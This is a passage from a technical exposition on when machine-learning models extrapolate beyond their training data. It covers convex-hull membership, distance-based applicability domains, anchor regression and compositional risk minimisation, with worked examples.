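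A short argument shows how small that chance is. Take a ball of radius 1 around the origin. For each training point $x_i$, draw a smaller ball whose diameter runs from the origin to $x_i$. A point $y$ lies in this smaller ball exactly when $x_i \cdot y \ge |y|^2$. If $y$ lies in none of the smaller balls, then $x_i \cdot y < |y|^2$ for every training point, and so for every weighted average of them. But $y \cdot y = |y|^2$, so $y$ can't be such an average. The smaller balls therefore cover the hull. Each has at most $1/2^d$ of the large ball's volume, so

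$$P(\text{new point in the hull}) \le \frac{N}{2^d}.$$

With 11 trillion points in 100 dimensions, which should be about enough according to Balestriero and colleagues, the chance is below 1 in $10^{17}$.

Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, worked out how many points it really takes. If $N$ grows like $(d/2x)^{d/2}$, the chance that a new point lies in the hull approaches $e^{-x}$. For an even chance, $x$ is about 0.69:

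| Dimensions | Points before one lies in the hull of the others | Points for a new one to have an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 20,000 |
| 20 | 1,000 | $4 \times 10^{11}$ |
| 30 | 30,000 | $10^{20}$ |
| 100 | $10^{15}$ | $10^{93}$ |

Both formulas hold only in the limit of many dimensions, so the values are rough orders of magnitude, especially in the first row. The correction greatly strengthens the case against the point hull, at least for points spread evenly through a ball.

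New points lie in the hull more often when the data are real images. With 50,000 training points in 30 dimensions, the bound allows at most 0.005 per cent of new points to lie in the hull. When Balestriero and colleagues reduced CIFAR images to 30 random combinations of their pixels, 15 per cent of the test images lay in the hull.

### Membership in pixels and in learned features

Balestriero and colleagues repeated this test with other images and with features from ResNet-18, both before and after training it on ImageNet. With 30 coordinates, these percentages of test images lay in the hull:

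| Coordinates | MNIST | CIFAR | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random combinations of pixels | 0 | 15 | 22 |
| Features of the untrained network | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Features of the trained network | 14 | 0 | 1 |

The table supports their conclusion that hull membership does not predict performance. Photographs are much easier to classify from a trained network's features than from random combinations of pixels, yet fewer photographs lie in the hull of the trained features than in the hull of the random combinations.

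However, the experiment didn't compare accuracy inside and outside the hull. At full size, all the test images are outside, so membership can't separate easy images from hard ones. It might still be informative in a space where only some test images lie inside.

### How far outside the hull are test images?

In *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, Yousefzadeh also measured the distance from each test image $x$ to the hull, by finding the weighted average of training images closest to it:

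$$\min_{\alpha}\; \Big\| x - \sum_i \alpha_i x_i \Big\|^2, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1.$$

The two most distant training images in CIFAR-10 are 13,621 units apart, which is the diameter of the training set's convex hull. The average distance between two training images is 4,838 units. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (Yousefzadeh and Mollick, 2021) reports that test images lie outside the hull by 1 to 27 per cent of its diameter. The average is 10 per cent, or about 1,400 units, which is much less than the typical distance between two training images. When Yousefzadeh randomly shuffled the pixels of all the images, the distances grew by orders of magnitude.

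Yousefzadeh and Mollick therefore keep the idea of extrapolation but also consider how far a test point lies from the hull. A new photograph of a truck lies a moderate distance outside the hull of CIFAR-10. Radiology images also lie outside it, but nobody expects a network trained on CIFAR-10 to classify them. Hull membership doesn't distinguish these two cases. Yousefzadeh and Mollick also cite an experiment by Webb and colleagues on visual analogies, in which networks did worse the further the test data lay from the hull.

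Direction matters as well, because the difference between a test image and the nearest point of the hull tends to show the object in the picture rather than just noise. In earlier work, Yousefzadeh and Huang reduced MNIST digits to 100 features and computed a separate hull for each digit class. Using only the distances to these hulls, they predicted the correct label for more than 98.5 per cent of test digits.

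Moving images into the hull can make them harder to classify. Yousefzadeh and Mollick replaced each CIFAR-10 test image with the nearest point of the hull, and a network's accuracy fell from above 90 per cent to 33 per cent. The replacements are blends of training images (26 in one example), and most look too vague for a person to classify. Much of the hull consists of similar blends, which are unlike any real photograph.

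Distance in pixel space is also a flawed measure, because the test images furthest from the hull are mostly very white or very black. Extremes of brightness produce large pixel differences. When distance is measured in the features of a trained network's last hidden layer, the furthest images are those unlike most of the training set.

### Testing membership and distance together

To compare the two predictors fairly, we need a space where a good share of test examples lies on each side of the hull's boundary. Bonnasse-Gahot built one in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*. He trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, took the 128 numbers in their last hidden layer, and trained a second network to compress these into 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and reconstruct the original 128.

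When each image was compressed to four or eight numbers, classification accuracy stayed almost unchanged and nearly all test images lay in the hull. This doesn't contradict Balestriero and colleagues, because a nonlinear compression can move points into the hull from outside. With 16 numbers, about half the test images lay inside, so Bonnasse-Gahot could use both hull membership and distance to the nearest training image to predict whether the network would classify an image correctly.

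Distance from the training data predicted error better than hull membership. Networks misclassified distant images more often, even when those images were inside the hull, and usually classified images just outside the hull correctly. Being inside the hull helped in some cases, but not reliably across networks and datasets. The exception to the link between distance and error was a simple type of network on CIFAR-10, for which some distance measures didn't show the usual pattern, but those networks classified CIFAR-10 poorly anyway.

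Zeni, Anelli and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials*, found much the same in models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. The models describe each atom's surroundings with a long list of numbers, which Zeni and colleagues compressed to its main directions of variation. Every test point lay in the hull when they kept two directions, but almost none did when they kept 10 to 20, even when the training and test data came from the same simple simulation. Many of the points still inside were exact copies of training points.

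The models needed these extra directions to reach their best accuracy, so they were most accurate in a space where most test points lay outside. Zeni and colleagues then estimated how densely the training data cover the region around each test point $x$:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{k-1}{M V}.$$

Here $M$ is the number of training points, and $V$ is the volume of the ball around $x$ that reaches its $k$-th nearest training point. The average error in the predicted forces was higher where this density was lower. The error at a given density depended on the model, the material and how the atoms were described.

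### Why this leaves the mixture hull untouched

The point hull is a set of examples, and the mixture hull is a set of distributions. The CIFAR-10 test images all lie outside the point hull, but they come from the training environment, which lies in the mixture hull. Conversely, if one training environment always produces 0 and the other always produces 10, a test environment that always produces 5 lies in the point hull but outside the mixture hull.

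There is a separate reason to expect new environments to fall outside the mixture hull. A mixture of $m$ training environments has only $m-1$ free weights, whereas environments can differ in any number of ways. Krueger and colleagues similarly argue that generalising to new domains may require extrapolation. For environments, too, it is therefore useful to know how far outside the hull they are.

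### Estimating the distance from the mixture hull

Given unlabelled data from the test environment, we can estimate its distance from the mixture hull in two steps.

First we fit the weights. We choose some features of the inputs and compute their averages $\bar\phi_i$ in each training environment and $\bar\phi_T$ in the test environment. We then look for the mixture that comes closest:

$$\min_{\lambda}\; \Big\| \bar\phi_T - \sum_i \lambda_i \bar\phi_i \Big\|^2, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1.$$

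This is the same calculation as Yousefzadeh's for images, with one point for each environment instead of one for each example.

Next we check for differences that the averages missed. We draw training inputs in the fitted proportions and train a classifier to distinguish them from the test inputs. As before, we estimate the H-divergence from the classifier's error rate on fresh inputs.

For example, a new hospital E might have 60 per cent younger patients, compared with 80 per cent at hospital A and 30 per cent at hospital B. If age is the only feature, the fitted weights are 0.6 on A and 0.4 on B, since 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60. This mixture matches E exactly on age, but a fifth of E's scans come from a new scanner that adds a grey border. The best classifier assigns scans with a border to E and all others to the mixture. It misclassifies 80 per cent of E's scans and none of the mixture's,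 which is 40 per cent of a balanced set, so the divergence is 2 × (1 − 2 × 0.4) = 0.4.

The model from earlier sections has a risk of 0.06 at A and 0.11 at B, so its risk on the fitted mixture is 0.6 × 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.11 = 0.08. If the correct diagnosis for each scan is the same everywhere, the bound without $\varepsilon$ adds half the divergence, which gives 0.28. The actual risk is still 0.08 if the border doesn't affect the model, and about 0.26 if the model fails on every scan with a border.

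A weak classifier misses differences and makes the estimated distance too small, while badly fitted weights make it too large. A very good classifier can also detect differences that don't affect the diagnostic model. If all of E's scans had the border, the divergence would be 2, its maximum, even if the border made no difference to the model. We can reduce this problem by giving the classifier the diagnostic model's features instead of the raw scans, but it then can't detect changes that those features leave out.

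Neither step detects a change in the correct labels. If E's doctors changed the diagnosis of one patient in ten, the estimated distance would stay the same, but the model's risk could rise by as much as 0.1. We'd need some labelled cases from E to find out whether the risk had risen.

### Applicability domains in chemistry

Chemists call the range of molecules for which a model's predictions should be reliable its *applicability domain*. *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026), a software library for working with molecules, offers 11 ways to define this domain, including the convex hull, the distance to the nearest training molecules, the distance to the centre of the data, and a box around the data.

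A common measure is the Tanimoto similarity, which is the number of structural features that two molecules share divided by the number that at least one of them has. *ToxLens* (2026), which predicts whether molecules are toxic, sorts its test molecules into quarters by their similarity to the closest training molecule. The main score is the probability that the model ranks a random toxic molecule above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. This score averaged 0.77 in the least similar quarter and 0.86 in the most similar. The model's predicted probabilities were also more accurate for molecules more similar to the training molecules.

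The tests behind these averages differed widely. For one hormone receptor, the score rose from 0.71 to 0.96, while for the Ames test, which detects damage to DNA, it hardly varied. In several other tests it didn't rise steadily, partly because some quarters contained few toxic molecules. *Physics-Based Molecular Fingerprints from Spectral Graph Theory* (2026) also finds distance only modestly useful for picking out unreliable predictions, but distance takes little computation and we can calculate it before training a model.

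Distant molecules might be harder to predict whatever the training set. To test this, *QT-Net* (2026) compares errors on the same molecules between models trained with and without a particular chemical group. In every configuration, the error increased with distance from the model's own training set. More training data widened the relative gap in error between molecules with rare atoms and molecules without them. Molecules with at least three rare atoms had 1.3 to 1.4 times the error of molecules with none when there were 160 training molecules, and 1.8 to 1.9 times with the full training set.

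Restricting a search for new molecules to a distance-based domain favours the least novel candidates, as *QSAR-Guided Generative Framework for the Discovery of Synthetically Viable Odorants* (2025) notes. The paper uses a model to predict which computer-generated molecules have a smell. Still, about a quarter of the 18,992 candidates were both inside the model's domain and unlike the known molecules in two other collections.

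### Areas of applicability on maps

Ecologists use models to fill in maps of soil, vegetation or wildlife from measurements at a limited number of places. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, developed a way to mark the parts of such a map where the model's reported error should hold. For each new location, they:

1. put the predictors, such as temperature and rainfall, on a common scale;
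2. multiply each predictor by its importance in the trained model;
3. find the distance to the nearest training point;
4. divide it by the average distance between training points.

The dissimilarity index is the distance to the nearest training point divided by the average distance between training points. In one example, these distances are 2.46 and 2.29, so the index is 1.07. The *area of applicability* contains all locations with an index below a threshold.

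To set the threshold, they calculate the index for each training point, measuring distance only to points in other cross-validation folds. Cross-validation leaves out one part of the data (a fold) at a time and tests a model trained on the rest, so these distances show how unfamiliar the points were when the model's error was measured. They recommend a threshold that 95 per cent of the training points fall below. A later version in *waywiser* (2023) uses the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

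Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on 972 simulated maps of Europe, where they knew the true value at every location. Inside the area of applicability, the average error differed from the cross-validation error by only 0.002. In one case with 50 training points and true values between 0 and 1, the errors were:

| Part of the map | Typical error | Correlation with the true values |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the area | 0.07 | 0.97 |
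| Outside the area | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Whole map | 0.10 | 0.92 |

The cross-validation error was 0.08. The index correlated with the size of the error at 0.71, or 0.62 when predictors weren't weighted by importance. Disagreement among the model's decision trees, the usual warning sign, had a very different pattern from the true error.

An area of applicability can have holes, unlike a convex hull. A location with an unusual combination of temperature and rainfall may lie in the middle of the hull but outside the area, because it is far from every training point. King and Zeng pointed out this weakness in their own hull test. A location slightly warmer than any in the training data lies outside the hull but can still be inside the area.

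Because the nearest training point may be an outlier, *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) also counts the training points within the threshold.

### New materials within familiar territory

Researchers often test models of materials by leaving every material that contains a certain element, or every crystal with a certain symmetry, out of the training data. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran over 700 such tests in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, mostly predicting the energy of forming a material from its elements. They found that the tests usually aren't very hard, even though they look like extrapolation. When they left out one element at a time, a neural network reached an $R^2$ above 0.95 for 85 per cent of the elements, and a much simpler model based on decision trees did so for 68 per cent.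 Both models did badly on a few elements, mainly hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen.

To see why, Li and colleagues mapped the models' features onto two dimensions and estimated the density of training data around each test material. Most of the supposedly new materials lay in well-covered regions:

| Left out of training | Share of test materials in covered regions |
|---|---|
| Materials with five or more elements | 92% |
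| All elements in the fifth row of the periodic table | 93% |
| Magnesium | 76% |
| Oxygen | 13% |

Predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9 for the few oxygen compounds in covered regions and close to 0 for the rest. Removing a symmetry class from the training data often leaves very similar crystals in it, because a slight distortion can turn a cubic crystal into one of another class.

Coverage also affected whether more data helped. For materials with five or more elements, the error fell steadily as the training set grew. For hydrogen compounds in the largest database, the error increased fivefold as the training set grew from 10,000 to a million materials. This fits the learning curves of Zhang and colleagues, where more data helped on mildly rotated photographs but not on strongly rotated ones.

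The two-dimensional maps need some caution. Balestriero and colleagues used eight standard methods to flatten the corners of a high-dimensional cube into two dimensions. No corner lies in the hull of the others, but many appeared to lie among them in the resulting pictures. Li and colleagues used a different method and measured density instead of hull membership, but flattening can distort density too. The link between density and error was also clear only on average, and loose for individual materials.

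Another test used density without flattening the data. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) predicts how much energy it takes to remove an electron from a material's surface. Both the predictions and the model's estimates of its own uncertainty were worse for materials farther from the training data. A distance threshold correctly classified about 95 per cent of predictions as reliable or unreliable. Calling every prediction reliable would have been right about 90 per cent of the time, but the threshold classified very few unreliable predictions as reliable.

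### Where distance fails

Distance depends on how we describe the data. Taking the logarithm of a predictor would hardly change the decision-tree models that Meyer and Pebesma used, but it could greatly change the area of applicability. In the materials tests, a language model given descriptions of crystals did worst on most of the left-out elements, though it did well on elements it had been trained on. Li and colleagues suspect this is because it treated each element's name as an unrelated word, while the other models received properties such as electronegativity, which place a new element near similar ones.

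A large distance doesn't always mean a large error. Meyer and Pebesma give an example where the prediction happens to stay close to the truth well beyond the last training point. They interpret a high index to mean that the error is unknown. They also expect the index to track error less closely in practice than in their simulations, where the predictors fully determined the true values. When the predictors explain little, errors can be large even next to a training point.

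On the coloured digits, distance to the nearest training example was a very poor predictor of error. Colour disagrees with shape in about a third of the training pictures, so almost every test picture has close neighbours in the training set. Yet ERM did far worse than chance on the test pictures, because when colour and shape disagree, the label usually matches the colour in training but the shape in the test.

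The distance between environments at least gives a warning here. Colour and shape agree in 65 per cent of pictures in the nearest training environment and in 30 per cent in the test environment, so a classifier that detects agreement gives a divergence of 2 × (0.65 − 0.30) = 0.7. The labels for the same pictures have also changed, but the divergence can't reflect that.

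## When does a model do well outside the hull?

A test environment can lie outside the mixture hull because it is easier than the training environments, as we saw with hospital D, and the model's risk there can be much lower than on any mixture. Suppose a model is wrong on 30 per cent of hard inputs and 5 per cent of easy ones, whichever environment they come from. In one training environment 50 per cent of the inputs are hard, and in the other 80 per cent are. The risks are then 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.175 and 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.25, and the risk on every mixture lies between these values. A test environment with 10 per cent hard inputs is outside the hull, because every mixture has at least 50 per cent, and the risk there is 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.075.

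This test environment is an affine combination of the training environments with weights of 7/3 and −4/3. Combining the training risks with the same weights again gives 7/3 × 0.175 − 4/3 × 0.25 = 0.075. So if we knew the share of hard inputs, we could predict the risk without any test labels. But the large weights magnify errors. If our estimates of the two training risks are independent, each with a standard error of 0.01, the predicted risk has a standard error of 0.027.

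The example is an easy case because both kinds of input occur in training and the model's error rate on each stays the same. When the test inputs, or combinations of their features, never occur in training, we need an assumption about how the correct predictions extend beyond the training data.

### Inputs beyond the training range

Without such an assumption, no guarantee is possible. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) considers predicting a number $Y = f(X) + \text{noise}$, where $f$ may be any continuous function. Suppose all training inputs lie between 0 and 1, and $f(x) = x$ fits the training data perfectly. A continuous function that equals $x$ up to 1 and then climbs to $2 + M$ at $x = 2$ fits just as well. Any prediction at $x = 2$ is wrong by at least $M/2$ for one of these functions, and $M can be as large as we like.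 The paper proves more generally that for any prediction rule and any number $c$, some data source matches the training data exactly but makes the rule's worst-case squared error exceed the best achievable one by at least $c$.

To predict outside the training range, we have to restrict the class of functions so that any two that agree on that range agree everywhere. More data between 0 and 1 can't replace this restriction. Polynomials of a fixed degree meet the condition, and so do smooth functions that continue in a straight line beyond the training range. If $f$ belongs to such a class and the training data determine it within their range, Christiansen and colleagues prove that a learner can find the best worst-case predictor for a broad set of test environments, however far away they are. But we can't tell from the training data whether the class is right, because a curve that straightens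 at 1 may fit them as well as one that keeps bending.

A weaker assumption is that the slope of $f$ never exceeds some value $K$. Let $\delta$ be the largest distance from any test input to the nearest point of the training range. As in King and Zeng's bound, two functions that agree on the training range can then differ by at most $2K\delta$ at a test input, so the excess squared error is at most $4K^2\delta^2$. (This holds if no hidden variable links the test inputs to the noise. Otherwise the bound has a further term proportional to $\delta$.)

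The bound depends on an input's distance from the nearest training input, not on whether it lies inside the point hull. If the training inputs lie in $[0, 1]$ and $[9, 10]$, the bound is $64K^2$ for an input of 5, which is inside the hull, and $4K^2$ for an input of 11, which is outside.

A learner may also get a little information about the test environment. In *Towards Understanding Extrapolation*, Kong, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the learner one or a few unlabelled inputs from outside the training range. Whether it can then recover the correct labels depends on how smooth the surface containing the data is and on the kind of shift. They treat shifts that affect the whole input separately from those that affect only a small part of it.

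### Stable causal mechanisms

A model can also extrapolate by predicting the label from its direct causes. If the inputs change but the process that produces the label does not, the relationship between the label and those causes stays the same. It can therefore hold in environments far from the training ones.

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, give a small example that we can read as a medical one. Two hospitals prescribe a drug. One gives doses one unit above average ($A = 1$) and the other one unit below ($A = -1$). Both also give more to sicker patients, but the severity $H$ of the illness isn't in the data. The outcome $Y$ is a score for symptoms, which the drug makes slightly worse:

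$$X = A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y.$$

Here $X$ is the dose, and $H$, $\varepsilon_X$ and $\varepsilon_Y$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The causal effect of one unit of the drug is 1. Ordinary least squares, which is ERM with squared error, estimates a coefficient of 1.67, because a high dose is also a sign of severe illness.

At a new hospital where doses are higher by $t$, a model that predicts $bX$ has an expected squared error of

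$$(b-1)^2t^2 + (3-b)^2 + (b-1)^2 + 1.$$

The causal coefficient, $b = 1$, gives an error of 5 for every $t$, while the error for any other coefficient grows without limit as $t$ grows. Christiansen and colleagues prove more generally that, for linear models, if shifts can be arbitrarily large in every direction, only the causal function has the lowest worst-case error.

The causal function also has the lowest worst-case error if the test environment might be a randomised trial. Doses in a trial don't depend on severity, so they carry no information about $H$. No coefficient can therefore get the error below 5 in a trial, and the causal coefficient's error never exceeds 5.

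We can find the causal coefficient here by comparing the hospitals. Their average doses and average scores both differ by 2, so the coefficient is 2/2 = 1. This works only because the choice of hospital affects the symptoms solely through the dose. But the causal coefficient is often too conservative. At the two training hospitals, its error is 5, compared with 3.67 for least squares.

### Anchor regression

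Anchor regression is a compromise between least squares and the causal coefficient. It uses a variable that explains some of the differences in the training data, called the anchor, which in our case is the hospital. The method splits each prediction error into the average error at that hospital and the remainder, and gives the averages a weight of $\gamma$:

$$\min_b\; \mathbb{E}\big[(r - \bar r_A)^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\bar r_A^{\,2}\big], \qquad r = Y - bX.$$

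Here $\bar r_A$ is the average of $r$ at hospital $A$. With $\gamma = 1$, this is ordinary least squares. As $\gamma$ grows, the average errors at the hospitals shrink towards zero. (Risk Extrapolation penalises differences between the hospitals' risks instead.)

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that in linear models this objective equals the worst-case squared error over a set of shifts. In the example, the average errors are $1-b$ and $-(1-b)$, so the second term is $\gamma(b-1)^2$. That is the first term of the formula for a new hospital, with $t^2 = \gamma$. Minimising the objective therefore guards against all shifts up to $\sqrt\gamma$. For $\gamma = 5$, the limit is 2.24, more than twice the shift at either training hospital. From the formula, we get these errors:

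| Shift in dose | Least squares ($b = 1.67$) | Anchor regression, $\gamma = 5$ ($b = 1.29$) | Causal coefficient ($b = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5 |
| 1 (as in training) | 3.67 | 4.10 | 5 |
| 2.24 | 5.44 | 4.43 | 5 |
| 5 | 14.33 | 6.06 | 5 |

The factor hull of the training shifts is the interval from −1 to 1. In this example, least squares has the lowest worst-case error for exactly this interval, and anchor regression has the lowest for a wider one. The least-squares interval matches the hull only because the example has two equally common environments. With three equally common shifts of −1, 0 and 1, the mean squared shift is 2/3, so $\gamma = 1$ covers shifts only up to 0.82, which leaves out two of the training environments.

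*Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) describes $\gamma$ as the factor by which we multiply the heterogeneity observed in training. We have to choose $\gamma$ ourselves, because we can't determine from the training data which value we will need. If we choose too low a value, we may do worse than with the causal coefficient. In the example, this happens for $\gamma = 5$ once the shift exceeds 3.46.

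The guarantee also covers only the directions in which the training environments differ. Our two hospitals differ in dose but not in severity, so it does not cover a hospital with sicker patients. If average severity rises by $t$ and doses follow it, the squared error is $5 + 4t^2$ for the causal coefficient and $3.22 + 1.78t^2$ for least squares. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a similar example, in which the causal coefficient does worse than both least squares and anchor regression at every shift in the hidden variable. If the training hospitals had differed in severity, anchor regression would have covered larger shifts in severity too, although we could no longer have found the causal coefficient by comparing hospitals.

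Linearity is also essential. Suppose the anchor is hospital size, which can affect doses through any continuous function. We then can't infer anything about the doses at a hospital with 2,000 beds from the doses at hospitals with 100 to 500. Christiansen and colleagues prove that every model except the causal one can then have an arbitrarily large error, even if the effect of the dose on the outcome is known to be linear.

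### Additive functions

Often every value of every feature occurs in training, and only the combinations are new. Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, study this case for functions of the form

$$f(x) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_d(x_d),$$

where each $f_i$ can be any function of its own feature. They assume that the distribution of each feature by itself (its *marginal*) hardly changes between training and test, while the joint distribution may change a great deal. They prove that such models extrapolate if the covariance of the features is well-conditioned, which rules out features that are nearly copies of one another.

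The case of two features with unchanged marginals shows why. The difference between the learned and the correct function is also additive, so we can write it as $c + g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2)$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ average zero. Let $\rho$ be the largest correlation between any function of $x_1$ and any function of $x_2$ in the training data.

1. In the test environment, the average of $(g_1+g_2)^2$ is at most twice the average of $g_1^2 + g_2^2$. The latter depends only on the marginals, so it is the same as in training.
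2. In training, the average of $(g_1+g_2)^2$ is at least $1-\rho$ times the average of $g_1^2+g_2^2$, because $g_1$ and $g_2$ can cancel only as far as they are correlated.

The test error is therefore at most $2/(1-\rho)$ times the training error, where error means the average squared difference from the correct function.

For example, suppose that a third of the patients in a study took drug A, a third took drug B, and a third took neither. The correlation between taking A and taking B is −0.5, so $\rho$ is 0.5 and the factor is 4. In the test environment, a third of the patients take both drugs and the rest take neither. The share taking each drug is still a third, so a training error of 0.01 guarantees a test error of at most 0.04. No mixture of the training groups contains patients on both drugs, and the bound based on density ratios would be infinite. The additive model can still make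 a prediction for these patients:

$$\hat f(\text{both}) = \hat f(\text{A only}) + \hat f(\text{B only}) - \hat f(\text{neither}).$$

The guarantee fails if the drugs interact. If taking them together adds 2 to the outcome beyond their separate effects, a model that fits the training data perfectly has a squared error of 4 for patients on both drugs, and 1.33 on average overall. We could not have detected the interaction from the study. The guarantee would also fail if every patient in the study had taken either both drugs or neither, because $\rho$ would be 1 and we couldn't separate their effects. It also doesn't cover doses that nobody took in training.

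*Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) studies sums of two functions, one from a simpler class than the other. It finds that the test error is less sensitive to a change in how the features combine than to a change in the marginal distribution of the features that the more complex function uses. Its main analysis assumes finite density ratios for simplicity, so that analysis doesn't cover entirely new combinations of features.

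### Learning interactions from single drugs

Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, show that data on single drugs can sometimes reveal an interaction. Their training data resemble the thin L from the reinforcement-learning section, since only one feature at a time differs from its default value. The key assumption concerns the position of the noise. In a simple version of their model, the outcome is

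$$Y = g(x_1 + x_2 + \varepsilon),$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the doses, $g$ is an increasing function, and $\varepsilon$ is a standard normal variable that represents how strongly a patient reacts. If $g$ is curved, the drugs interact.

Suppose training doses range from 0 to 1. Among patients who take one unit of the first drug and none of the second, about 16 per cent have $\varepsilon$ above 1, so the 84th percentile of their outcomes is $g(1 + 0 + 1) = g(2)$. This is also the median outcome for patients who take one unit of each drug, so we can learn the typical reaction to both drugs from strong reactions to one.

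This works only if we model the whole distribution of outcomes, not just its average. It also fails if the noise is added after the function, as in $Y = g(x_1+x_2) + \varepsilon$, because the spread of outcomes is then only measurement error and the training data constrain $g$ only between 0 and 1. *Engression* (2023) had already used noise inside the function to extrapolate in a single variable.

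The full model of Šola and colleagues adds a separate function for each feature and allows several interaction terms. They prove that under their assumptions, single-feature data determine the outcomes for every combination of values seen in training. One assumption is that the interaction terms together always rise, or always fall, with the noise. Their neural-network version doesn't enforce all the assumptions, but they report that it generalised to unseen combinations in simulations, drug screens and the tuning of machine-learning models. They usually use a single interaction term and note that it is hard to tell from single-feature data whether this choice matters.

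We can sometimes turn a problem of new values into one of new combinations. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu et al., 2023) does this by rewriting the inputs. Suppose the training inputs range from 0 to 10 and we need a prediction at 12. We can write 12 as 8 + 4, which is a new pair made from a training input, 8, and a difference between training inputs, 4. The method then represents the function as a sum of products, each with one factor that depends on the starting point and one that depends on the difference. This suits a function such as $x^2$, since $(8+4)^2 = 8^2 + 2\cdot 8\cdot 4 + 4^2$, but not every function has such a simple form.

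### New combinations of attributes

In classification, the input is often an image, and the features that combine are attributes such as the bird and the background in Waterbirds. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, remove one group from the training data entirely, for example water birds on land, and ask whether a classifier can still recognise it. They assume that the images $x$ with attributes $z = (z_1, \dots, z_m)$ have the distribution

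$$p(x \mid z) = \frac{1}{Z(z)}\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^m E_i(x, z_i)\Big).$$

Each *energy* $E_i(x, z_i)$ measures how badly the image fits one attribute, and $Z(z)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The attributes therefore contribute separately to the log-probability. This is much less restrictive than an additive rule for the image itself, because images with the same attributes can still vary in almost any way.

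To define which new combinations are within reach, Mahajan and colleagues write each combination as a list of zeros and ones, with one position for every possible value of every attribute. The *discrete affine hull* of the training combinations contains every combination whose list is an affine combination of the training lists. With the positions (water bird, land bird, water, land), we have

$$\underbrace{(1,0,0,1)}_{\text{water bird, land}} = \underbrace{(1,0,1,0)}_{\text{water bird, water}} + \underbrace{(0,1,0,1)}_{\text{land bird, land}} - \underbrace{(0,1,1,0)}_{\text{land bird, water}}.$$

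The weights are 1, 1 and −1, so the missing group lies outside the convex hull of the training lists but inside their discrete affine hull.

The same weights apply to the logarithms of the probabilities. Apart from a constant factor,

$$p(x\mid \text{water bird, land}) \propto \frac{p(x\mid\text{water bird, water})\; p(x\mid\text{land bird, land})}{p(x\mid\text{land bird, water})}.$$

If a model has the additive form and matches the true distributions of the three training groups, it must also match that of the fourth.

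This is quite different from an affine combination of the distributions themselves. Mahajan and colleagues illustrate their method with four groups of points in the plane, distributed in bell curves around (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The last group is missing from training. Multiplying the densities of the second and third groups and dividing by the density of the first gives exactly the bell curve around (−1, −1). Adding the second and third densities and subtracting the first gives negative values near (1, 1), which a probability density cannot have.

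Mahajan and colleagues also prove that no guarantee is possible beyond the discrete affine hull. For example, if the training data contain only water birds on water and land birds on land, every affine combination of the two lists has the same number in the first and third positions. The list for a water bird on land has 1 in the first position and 0 in the third, so it lies outside the hull. Intuitively, no guarantee is possible here because such data can't show which parts of a picture belong to the bird and which to the background.

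The discrete affine hull grows quickly as training combinations are added. With ten kinds of bird and ten backgrounds, the hull includes all 100 combinations if the training data has one kind of bird on every background and every kind of bird on one background, which takes only 19 combinations. If the training combinations are drawn at random, $2c(md + d\log d)$ draws are enough for the hull to include all $d^m$ combinations with probability above $1 - 1/c$, where $m$ is the number of attributes and $d$, which has to be fairly large, is the number of values per attribute. For three attributes with 100 values each, setting $c = 10$ gives about 15,200 draws to cover the million combinations with a probability above 90 per cent.

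Their method, compositional risk minimisation, first trains a classifier of the additive form to recognise all the attributes together. It then replaces the training frequencies of the groups with equal ones and calculates a correction for each group, including the missing ones, from the training images. They left out one group at a time and averaged the accuracy in the worst test group, in per cent:

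| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 43.0 | 39.0 | 7.5 |
| Group DRO | 42.3 | 67.8 | 34.3 |
| Best method that adjusts for group frequencies | 75.5 | 57.4 | 55.0 |
| Compositional risk minimisation | 78.7 | 81.8 | 58.7 |
| Group DRO, no group left out | 87.3 | 91.0 | 57.0 |

Group DRO lost 45 points on Waterbirds because it can't give weight to a group that is missing from the training data. The new method depended on the calculated correction, and without it accuracy fell to 55.7 per cent on Waterbirds and 58.9 per cent on CelebA. On NICO++, which has up to 360 groups, the new method had a small advantage over group DRO, with 40.3 per cent accuracy against 36.7 per cent.

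The method needs attribute labels for the training images and an assumption about how common each group will be in the test data. The energies also may not be additive. For instance, if water birds had different plumage on land, no picture from the three training groups would show it.

A less obvious limitation is that the theorem requires the first classifier to be correct for *every* possible image, not just for those that are likely in training. In the example with four bell curves, the training groups overlap with the missing one, so some training points lie near its centre at (−1, −1). If the centres were at ±10 instead of ±1, practically no training points would lie near the missing group's centre. The formula would still be correct, but the classifier would again have to score inputs correctly beyond the training range.

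### What standard networks do beyond their data

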